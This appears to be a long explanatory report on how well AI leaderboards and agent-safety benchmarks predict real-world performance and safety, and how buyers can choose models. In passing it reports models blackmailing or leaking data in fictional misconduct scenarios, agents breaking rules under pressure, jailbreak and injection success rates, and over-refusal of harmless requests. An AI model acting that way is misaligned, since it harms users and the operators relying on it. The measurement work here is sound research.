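Suppose that a share π of the records are unsafe (here π is just a label for that share) and that a program answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It catches every unsafe record, so R = 1. A share π of its verdicts are right, so P = π. Its score is

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so π is 0.527 and the program scores 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

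F1's weakness is that it gives no credit for clearing a harmless record. Such records affect the score only when the model wrongly flags one, which lowers precision. Llama 3.1 8B and o3-mini both have an F1 of about 0.70, but Llama caught nearly every unsafe record while flagging 96% of the harmless ones, and o3-mini flagged only 3% of the harmless records but missed almost half of the unsafe ones. A company choosing a model to monitor its agents couldn't tell from the official score that Llama would raise constant alarms and o3-mini would raise few but miss many unsafe actions.

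Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the shares of unsafe and harmless records judged correctly. The program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.5, Llama 3.1 8B gets 0.52 and o3-mini gets 0.76. The first table uses only the share of harmless records judged correctly. That measure has the opposite weakness to F1, because a model could get a perfect score by calling everything safe.

The choice of measure also affects whether R-Judge scores seem to follow general ability. Across 20 models, MMLU scores correlated at 0.76 with F1, 0.71 with balanced accuracy and only 0.16 with the share of harmless records recognised. All three measures are based on the same answers.

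### What knowledge scores predict

Two tests can agree simply because more capable models do better on both, as Ren and colleagues' work on safetywashing would suggest. Partial rank correlation removes the part of the agreement that a third measurement, here knowledge, explains. Models are first ranked on the safety test, the outcome of interest and knowledge. A straight line then predicts each model's safety rank from its knowledge rank, and the model's distance above or below the line shows how much safer or less safe it is than predicted. A second line does the same for the outcome. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets of distances.

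If x is the safety rank, y the outcome and z knowledge, the basic version comes to

partial r = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

If a safety test has a correlation of 0.48 with an outcome, and knowledge has a correlation of 0.8 with the test and 0.6 with the outcome, the numerator of the partial correlation is 0.48 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The safety test then adds nothing to what knowledge already predicts. If the correlation between the test and the outcome were 0.70 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.46. Wang and colleagues rank the distances again before correlating them, so their figures can differ a little from this formula.

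The analysis used three outcomes from outside the four benchmarks: success at 40 customer-service tasks for a simulated shop, conduct in fictional scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or leak confidential information, and resistance to three standard jailbreaks applied to 50 forbidden requests. The first row of the table gives ordinary rank correlations and the other rows give partial ones. Each cell is based on 19 to 21 models.

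| Predictor | Customer-service success | Avoiding misconduct | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge score | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge, knowledge removed | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent, knowledge removed | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm, knowledge removed | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

A model's knowledge predicted fairly well how it would do at the customer-service work, but not whether it would behave well. The more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse in the misconduct scenarios, though there were large exceptions. For example, o3-mini scored far higher on GPQA than Mistral Large but blackmailed or leaked in 1% of its decisions, compared with 85% for Mistral Large.

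Wang and colleagues later added 19 newer models to the misconduct test. Across all 40, the correlation with knowledge shrank from −0.44 to −0.16 (95% interval −0.54 to 0.22), and among the new models alone it was 0.07. For jailbreaks, the correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.34 across 41 models (0.03 to 0.60). The intervals around both changes include zero, so it is unclear whether newer models differ from older ones. The safest reading for a buyer is that knowledge predicts little about either kind of conduct.

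None of the safety benchmarks detectably improved the prediction of customer-service success. This is only weak evidence that they are unrelated, because with about 18 models the analysis could reliably detect only partial correlations of around 0.62 or more.

### One strong link

The 0.72 correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance is the only large figure in the lower part of the table. Its 95% interval, from resampling whole developers, is 0.17 to 0.97. Wang and colleagues note that both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. They interpret the result as agreement between two measurements of one behaviour, not as evidence that either test measures safety in general. The other figures in the AgentHarm row support that reading, because the same scores had a partial correlation of only 0.13 with avoiding misconduct.

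Both tests might simply reward models that refuse everything. Wang and colleagues checked this with harmless requests that sound dangerous, and found that how often 17 models refused them was unrelated to their AgentHarm scores (ρ = −0.01). Missing data are a more serious problem, because two models had no usable AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90 on AgentHarm, the partial correlation would fall to 0.46 and its interval would include zero.

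One test of harmful compliance can probably stand in for another when the aim is to separate clearly safer models from clearly less safe ones. But even when two tests have a correlation of 0.72, about a quarter of model pairs rank in the opposite order on the second test.

### Models of similar ability from different developers

Safety varied widely between developers, even among models with similar knowledge scores. o3-mini, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had nearly the same knowledge score, but they avoided misconduct in 99%, 70% and 19% of their decisions. On jailbreaks, several models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored 0.98 or 0.99, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.37 and Mistral Large scored 0.09.

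Wang and colleagues estimated the developer's effect with 33 models from the seven developers that had at least three each. After they removed the effect of knowledge, the developer accounted for about 34% of the remaining variation in misconduct ranks and 57% in jailbreak ranks. When they left out one developer at a time, the estimates ranged from 27% to 39% for misconduct and from 41% to 69% for jailbreaks.

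The relationship between knowledge and safety also seems to differ within each developer's range of models:

| Developer | Models | Knowledge and avoiding misconduct (ρ) | Knowledge and resisting jailbreaks (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5 | −0.90 | 0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |

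Most of these figures mean little individually because each covers only four to eight models. Together, they make it unsurprising that the overall correlation changes when the panel does. But the mix of developers doesn't fully explain the change. When Wang and colleagues drew sets of models from the larger panel with the same developer mix as the original 21, the typical correlation with avoiding misconduct was −0.17, not −0.44.

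Differences in safety training are a plausible cause, but the study can't show that. It includes only a few models from each developer, and exams such as MMLU don't test some skills that matter for agents, so models with equal knowledge scores may still differ in ability.

### Four benchmarks and twelve newer models

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion two months earlier in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. They catalogued 40 agent safety benchmarks and found that 24 of them don't measure whether the agent is useful.

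Li and colleagues then compared 12 models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether an agent breaks rules when under pressure to meet a target. The four rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.10 (p = 0.94), which is less agreement than the 0.25 that four unrelated rankings would average. They conclude that the choice of benchmark can lead to contradictory judgements about which models are safe.

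Two of the four columns weaken this evidence. On InjecAgent, ten of the 12 models resisted all 50 attacks, so the ranking is almost entirely ties. On AgentDojo, attacks supposedly succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is hard to reconcile with other results. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the documentation for a public version of the test, lists success rates of 31.4% against GPT-4o and 8.5% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both much older models. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) reports success rates of 0% to 2.2% for single attempts at a standard AgentDojo attack against seven newer models.

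The column may therefore be reversed, with resistance recorded as vulnerability. Li and colleagues defend it by noting that the models rank alike in four of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, but the models would also rank alike if the scale were reversed in all four. Recalculated from the rounded scores for the 11 models with complete results, W is 0.19 with the column as published (the difference from 0.10 may come from how ties were treated). With the column reversed, W is 0.56, which would rarely occur by chance. Much of that agreement would come from Grok 4.20, which would then be the least safe model on all four tests.

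The remaining columns still contain clear disagreements. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the safest models on AgentHarm, with a harm score of 0.06, but it broke the rules in 45% of ODCV-Bench runs, the second-highest rate of the 12 models. Llama 4 Maverick gave in to 42% of InjecAgent's attacks, while no other model exceeded 2%, yet it had the second-lowest rate of rule-breaking on ODCV-Bench. The ρ between AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, calculated from the published scores of 11 models, is about 0.3, which is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one.

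### Do tests of different behaviours need to agree?

Wang and colleagues don't treat the disagreement as a fault in any of the benchmarks. Judging someone else's conduct, ignoring a stranger's instructions and turning down a harmful job are different behaviours. A person can be good at spotting fraud and still commit it, for example. The disagreement matters only to someone who uses one of the scores to measure an agent's overall safety.

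This reply works less well for tests that are supposed to measure the same thing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept their makers said they measured. Capability tests in the same group consistently ranked models similarly. Rankings on tests of refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection often had correlations near zero or negative, even within the same group. Desai and colleagues caution that this may be because the concepts have several aspects, not because the tests are bad.

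They also found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that look suspicious. A model that ranks high for refusal may therefore be a poor choice for someone whose users ask legitimate questions about drugs or weapons.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the tests are marked. In Desai and colleagues' data, two benchmarks that both used an AI judge tended to rank models alike even if they covered different concepts. To separate the effect of the marking from that of the questions, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five benchmarks based on AI companies' usage policies and marked 13 open models' answers to each set of questions with all five benchmarks' marking methods. Changing the marking method moved a model's rate of unsafe answers more than changing the questions did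 (a median standard deviation of 15.5 points against 9.9), though they call this only suggestive because they tested just 13 models. One method rated 97% of the answers to its own benchmark's questions as unsafe, while the other four rated between 12% and 45% of the same answers unsafe.

The safest and least safe models kept their places under most combinations, and Gemma 2 was always among the three safest. Most of the unstable models had been adapted for a specialized field, including a finance model that moved by as many as nine places. The panel also included models altered to stop them refusing requests, which makes the extremes easy to rank.

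Agreement also depended on the type of harm. The average ρ between benchmarks was 0.84 for fraud and 0.85 for adult content, but 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. A bank worried about fraud could use almost any of these benchmarks to shortlist models, but a hospital worried about privacy would get different shortlists from different benchmarks. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched the categories by name, so two benchmarks' "privacy" questions may cover different things.

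The ranking can change with the attacker's aim, even within one kind of attack. In one set of tasks in *On Task, Off Track*, Claude Opus 5 was the hardest model to push into a harmful outcome, with attacks succeeding 4.1% of the time. When the attacker wanted only an incorrect outcome, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 19.2% of the time, and Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model, at 9.6%.

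Averaging several tests partly solves this problem for capability, but it may not for safety. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models on bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusal, and estimated the reliability of a combined score at 0.25. With only six models, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.88, so the average could be nearly worthless or very good, and Gringras advises against using it to decide whether to deploy a model. The harness can also raise one model's score and lower another's. When software split each sycophancy question among several copies of a model, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better.

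## Choosing a model or tool from a leaderboard

Selection loss is how much worse the model chosen from a leaderboard does on the user's task than the best candidate would have done. It matters more to someone choosing a single model than the correlation between two whole rankings. A leaderboard can put many pairs of models in the wrong order and still lead to almost no selection loss, if the misordered models are about equally good at the task.

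### From a correlation to a loss

Suppose a buyer has n candidates whose leaderboard scores and task scores follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ. Put both scores on a scale where the average candidate has 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A model that stands x above average on the leaderboard then stands, on average, ρx above average on the task. Let m be the average maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. The top-listed model stands about m above average on the leaderboard and so about ρm above average on the task, where the best candidate stands m above average. This gives

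expected selection loss = m − ρm = (1 − ρ) × m

With ten candidates and a ρ of 0.5, the candidate ranked first on the leaderboard scores on average 0.77 standard deviations below the best candidate on the buyer's task. A candidate picked at random scores 1.54 below on average, so using the leaderboard reduces the gap by a fraction equal to ρ, which is half in this case.

The buyer could instead test the leaderboard's top three on the real task and keep the best. The top three of ten average 1.07 standard deviations above the mean on the leaderboard, so they average 0.53 above it on the task when ρ is 0.5. Their task scores still vary almost as much as those of all models, with a standard deviation of about 0.91, because the leaderboard explains only a quarter of the variance. The best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above its group's mean, so the winner scores about 0.53 +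 0.85 × 0.91 = 1.30 above average on the task. This cuts the loss from 0.77 to 0.24, and testing five models would cut it to about 0.09.

The table shows the same calculation for other correlations, with results in standard deviations of the ten candidates' task scores. The calculation assumes that the buyer's test always finds the best of the three.

| Correlation ρ | Loss from taking the leader | Loss from testing the top three |
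|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 0.73 (Epoch AI's median between benchmarks) | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 1.23 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 1.54 | 0.69 |

In the last row the leaderboard is useless, so the buyer is in effect testing three models picked at random. That buyer still loses less than one who trusts a leaderboard with a correlation of 0.5 and tests nothing.

Multiplying these figures by the standard deviation of the candidates' scores on the task converts them to points. If the standard deviation is six points, choosing the leader at a ρ of 0.5 loses about 4.6 points. If it is half a point, the loss is about 0.4 points, which few buyers would notice.

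The loss from choosing the leaderboard's top model is larger when the candidates are close in general ability, in points as well as in standard deviations. In the earlier model with a shared part G and a test-specific part E, this loss is m × E/√(G + E). With ten candidates, that is 0.49 points for the wide panel (G = 9, E = 1) and 1.38 points for the leading models alone (G = 0.25, E = 1). The leaderboard helps a buyer avoid weak models when candidates differ a great deal in general ability, but it doesn't measure most of what separates close rivals on the task.

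### Losses that researchers have measured

Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?*, directly measured selection loss for 43 vision-language models, which classify pictures by matching them to the written names of the classes. For each of 22 image tasks, they hid every model's score on that task and chose a model using the scores on the other tasks, including ImageNet. The table gives the average gap in accuracy between the chosen model and the best one.

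| Way of choosing | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|
| Leader on ImageNet | 7.23 |
| Leader on the single most similar task | 6.43 |
| Best average over all the other tasks | 5.83 |
| Best average, with similar tasks counting for more | 4.66 |
| The one model that is best on average over the 22 tasks, known only in hindsight | 5.52 |

An average of all the benchmarks, weighted by their similarity to the user's task, was the best guide. The weighting compares tasks by the type of picture, the meaning of the class names and how finely the classes divide their subject, and it needs no pictures from the user. A plain average was a better guide than the single most similar specialized benchmark, which was better than ImageNet. Any one benchmark is noisy and has its own quirks, and the less similar ones still add information. A single close match can work well, though, when someone who knows the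 task chooses it, as the spatial planning questions in AgentVQA suggest.

Kwon and colleagues developed that last method, and it looks fragile. Removing any one of its three comparisons raised the loss to between 5.91 and 8.22 points, worse than the plain average. A buyer without their software could reasonably average several public benchmarks, giving extra weight to those closest to the buyer's task, but should not expect the full gain.

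Kwon and colleagues also checked whether the usual measures of ranking quality identify the methods that choose good models. They compared six methods on each task, and in 43% of the comparisons, the method with the better Kendall's τ over the top five models picked the worse model. Anyone who sells or publishes a method for recommending models should therefore report the loss as well as the correlation.

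*Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (2026) evaluated InsightRank, a method that combines several indicators to predict which of 23 models will do best after fine-tuning. On nine tasks of outlining structures in scans, its shortlist of three included the best model only four times. But the best of the three was on average 0.24 points behind the winner on the Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline. On four of the tasks, this gap was 0.16 points for InsightRank, 1.13 for recommending the same three models every time, and 1.75 for picking three models at random.

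A buyer who wanted only the very best model would consider four out of nine a poor result, though the performance loss was trivial. InsightRank did worse on five tasks that involved labelling whole images, where its shortlist missed the best model every time. We can't tell whether those misses mattered without knowing how much performance was lost.

### How much of the leader's score is luck

The top score on a leaderboard tends to be too high even if the benchmark suits the buyer's task perfectly. Several models may be about equally good, and the one that comes first probably had some luck with the questions. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

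Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much luck inflates the top score on 14 benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, they drew 268 tasks at random, with repeats, from the benchmark's 500, ranked the 173 entries on them, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on all 500. They averaged this excess over 5,000 draws and scaled it down to the size of the full benchmark. The two entries that shared the lead in February 2026 had 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in the record during 2025 were smaller than that.

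To test the correction method, a winner was picked on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored on the other half. Across the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. The inflation was largest on two benchmarks with only 50 tasks each, at 3.07 and 3.86 points. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

The same redrawing shows which places on the list are uncertain. Using 80% intervals, Xu and colleagues put 13 of the 173 entries in an unresolved top tier, and using 95% intervals raises that to 24. A buyer can treat such a tier as tied and choose from it by price, or draw a shortlist from it. The two leading entries both used Claude 4.5 Opus inside different agent software, so some of the ties are between tools rather than models.

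### What a test of one's own costs

Shortlisting only works if the buyer's own test can separate the models. The statistics are in Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide from a researcher at Anthropic. If a model answers a share p of n independent items correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For two models tested on different items, the squared standard errors add up:

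standard error of the difference = √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n)

If two models have accuracies of 70% and 75%, their per-item variances are 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 and 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, which sum to 0.3975. For the five-point gap to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 2.5 points, which requires 0.3975/0.025² = 636 items per model.

The test needs fewer items if both models answer the same ones. Some items are hard for every model and others are easy for every model, so drawing too many hard ones by chance lowers both scores alike. If the correlation between the two models' results on each item is 0.5, this paired comparison needs about 320 items instead of 636. On those 320, only the better model would be right about 40 times, and only the weaker one about 24 times. The models would both be right or both be wrong on the other 256, so those items don't help to separate them.

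A gap of two standard errors is weak proof that one model is better, but it is more evidence than a buyer needs to choose between them. If the true gap is five points, a test of this size will show a gap of at least two standard errors only half the time, and raising that to 80% takes nearly twice as many items. But a buyer who picks the higher scorer will pick the better model about 98% of the time, or about 84% of the time with only 80 shared items.

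A small test is also enough to get much of the benefit of a shortlist. Suppose ten candidates have accuracies near 75% on the task, their true scores have a standard deviation of four points, and the leaderboard's ρ with the task is 0.5. The leaderboard's top model then scores 3.1 points below the best candidate on average. Choosing from the top three with a perfect test reduces this gap to 0.9 points. Testing each of the three on a different set of 200 items reduces it to 1.7, and testing them all on the same 200 items reduces it to 1.4.

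Test items often come in groups, such as ten questions about the same contract, and these give less information than ten independent ones. Miller found that allowing for groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. Many published standard errors may be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that typical evaluations of language models understate standard errors by 40% to 60%. That would make the true errors 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported. Running each item several times reduces the error where a model's answers vary. In Miller's example, collecting four answers per item instead of one halves the variance.

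Writing correct answers to an expert's questions usually takes most of the effort. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, Select-LLM, that reduces this work by choosing which questions an expert should answer. The program first runs every candidate on every question and treats all candidates as equally likely to be the best. It then picks the question on which the likeliest candidates' answers differ most, since a question they all answer alike doesn't help choose between them. An expert supplies the correct answer, the program raises the probability of the candidates whose answers were close to it, and the cycle repeats.

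On 23 datasets, Select-LLM needed 14.9% to 81.8% fewer expert answers than the best rival method to find the top model reliably. But if the buyer stops early, it can pick a much worse model. Durmazkeser and colleagues measured this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the number of answers at which Select-LLM found the best model in 70% of trials. In the worst 5% of trials, its choice was at least 14.4% behind the best model, compared with 2.0% to 2.6% for the other methods with the same number of answers. The buyer also pays to run every candidate on every item, and can't treat scores on the chosen items as overall accuracy, because those items are the contentious ones.

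Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Which LLM to pick?*, adapted the idea to a live stream of requests, where the program must decide immediately whether to ask the expert. They report savings of up to 71.67%.

### Choosing without correct answers

Some buyers have plenty of data but nobody to mark the results. They can train or prompt a second model to predict which of the first model's answers are wrong, then count the predicted errors. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, using tweets from 15 American cities and reviews of 15 types of Amazon product. They ranked the cities or product types by how well a given classifier would do on each.

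The best error predictor for the tweets, Google's Gemma 3 12B, reached an average ρ of 0.64 between the predicted and true rankings. On the reviews it reached only −0.02, and the best predictor, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 0.39. The classifier's accuracy varied less across product types than across cities (a standard deviation of 1.5 points against 2.8), so small prediction errors were enough to put the product types in the wrong order. Rammouz and colleagues ranked kinds of data by one classifier's accuracy and did not compare classifiers, so their evidence for choosing a model this way is indirect. It is also discouraging, because models on a shortlist usually have similar scores and a buyer without correct answers to check against can't know in advance which predictor will work.

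The more common approach is to let AI models mark the answers. Apartsin and Aperstein used a panel of AI judges to rank 13 models, giving less weight to judges who disagreed with the others, and their ranking matched the known order with a ρ of 0.95. Agreement among the judges does not protect against mistakes they share. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) also estimate how reliable each judge is in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*. They warn that if a ranking counts all judges equally, adding more data can increase confidence in a wrong result.

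AI judges also perform worst in specialized fields, where buyers most want to use them. Patel and colleagues describe industrial maintenance tasks on which agreement between raters (Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect) was 0.61 for AI judges and 0.74 to 0.82 for human experts. Buyers can reasonably use AI judges to narrow a long list to three or four models, and have people mark a few dozen answers to check the judges' order.

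### Scores predicted from other scores, and models that need fine-tuning

Programs like BenchPress can help with drawing up a shortlist by filling in candidates' missing public scores, but they can't replace the final test.

Buyers who plan to fine-tune should compare the candidates after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues measured a rise in Kendall's τ from 0.51 to 0.74, which corresponds to a rise in correlation from about 0.72 to 0.92 if scores follow a bell curve. With ten candidates, the loss from choosing the top-ranked model would fall from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.13. However, buyers can't look up the ranking behind the 0.74 figure, since public leaderboards list models as their developers released them. The practical substitute is to fine-tune the top three or four on a sample of the buyer's own examples, which also tests the model the buyer will deploy.

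### Price, harness and safety

Averaging price or safety into a single score hides the buyer's trade-offs. It's clearer to set a limit on each and rank the models that pass. The buyer can then work out the price of extra accuracy among those models. Suppose model A gets 75% of documents right at 4 cents each and model B gets 73% right at 1 cent each. On 100,000 documents, A costs $3,000 more and gets 2,000 more right, or $1.50 per extra correct document. If a clerk can fix an error for less than that, B is the better buy, even though it would rank lower on any accuracy leaderboard.

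The same calculation applies to settings. In one of the studies that Patel and colleagues collected, a simple search of reference documents got 50% to 68% of ten maintenance scenarios right in 9 to 20 seconds. A multi-step search got about 90% right but took around two minutes and used 4.5 to 10 times as many tokens. In another study, switching on extended reasoning made a planning agent 21.5% slower and raised its clarity score from 61% to 92%, but did not improve its data retrieval, so a buyer who needs only the data would wait longer for no benefit.

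The harness can change the order of models, so the test should run in the software the buyer will use. A lead of a few points on someone else's harness is a good reason to shortlist a model but a weak reason to choose it.

A buyer needs a separate safety test for the particular conduct that worries them, because agent-safety benchmarks rank models so differently. The test also needs more items, because the failures are rare. If a model leaks no confidential data in 300 attempts, its true leak rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that handles 10,000 requests a month would leak data about 100 times a month. Such a test can rule out a bad model, but it can seldom show which of two good ones is safer.

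### Judging leaderboards by what they predict

Patel and colleagues proposed in June 2026 that leaderboards should rank systems by "predictive validity", meaning how well a system's position on the benchmark forecasts its position elsewhere. They suggest three checks. The mildest splits a benchmark at random and compares the rankings on the two parts. Passing it proves little, they say, but failing it is damning. The others are the shifts to a new type of machine and to reworded scenarios. Each system would then get a score

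PV = α × (average score) − β × (variation in its rank across the three checks) − γ × (spread of its scores across scenarios)

with weights α, β and γ chosen so that the resulting order best predicts the order after the two harder shifts.

The aim is right, but Patel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has fitted the weights or tested the score. Oddly, the formula also penalizes a system that ranks fifth, third and first on the three checks for variation, but not one that ranks eighth on all three. The first system's higher average score may or may not make up for the penalty.

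They also list four conditions that would support their case that ordinary leaderboards mislead, and promise to publish a refutation if a controlled study doesn't confirm them. The first is a rank correlation below 0.85, and the second is that leading systems often drop out of the top five. The third is a correlation above 0.2 between a system's average and the variability of its results. The fourth is an overlap below 0.85 between the top ten by PV and the top ten by average, measured as the number of shared systems divided by the number that appear on either list.

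Some of these thresholds are too easy to meet. Two lists of ten that differ by one system share 9 of 11 distinct systems, an overlap of 0.82, which is low enough to qualify. A correlation below 0.85 can come from noise or from a panel of similar systems, even when rankings do transfer. The thresholds would mean more if they specified a range of systems and were compared with what chance alone produces.

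Much of the supporting evidence from Patel and colleagues concerns how agents score rather than how they rank. On the maintenance tasks where AI judges did poorly, the share of tasks that agents completed fell from 84.1% for bearings to 42.7% for motors, and from 80.6% to 48.6% when the questions imitated an operator's loose phrasing. Those drops matter to anyone who expects the advertised accuracy, but they leave open whether a different agent would have been the better choice. Patel and colleagues also ran all their checks within one benchmark and have no data linking a ranking to results in a working plant, such as how often operators overrule the agent.

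### What a leaderboard would have to publish

The most useful addition to a leaderboard would be each model's result on each item. A buyer could then make paired comparisons, recompute the ranking on the items closest to their work, and see whether two models fail on the same items. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, computes confidence intervals and significance tests from these results. When its developers reanalysed a public comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

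Leaderboards should also show the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues recommend publishing these ranges beside the raw ranks, along with tiers and scores corrected for the winner's curse. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) extends the idea to leaderboards that average many tasks, where a model's range also widens if its rank varies from task to task. It suggests that designers might drop tasks on which all models perform alike. Dropping them would make the ranking more precise, but buyers with such a task would no longer see that their choice of model hardly matters.

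Each leaderboard entry should state its harness, reasoning setting, retrieval method, cost and running time. Patel and colleagues want these in separate columns. In one of their studies, across 2,420 runs on electrical-grid tasks, changing only how the agent organized its work raised the success rate from 43.2% to 55.5%. A leaderboard that listed only the model's name would lead readers to credit the model with that gain.

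Finally, a leaderboard could report its own selection loss. Its operators would leave out one task at a time, pick the leader on the rest and publish how far that model falls short of the best one on the missing task, as Kwon and colleagues did. They would also need to report the loss for the top ten models alone, because the loss over the whole list would look smaller than the one a buyer choosing among the leaders faces.
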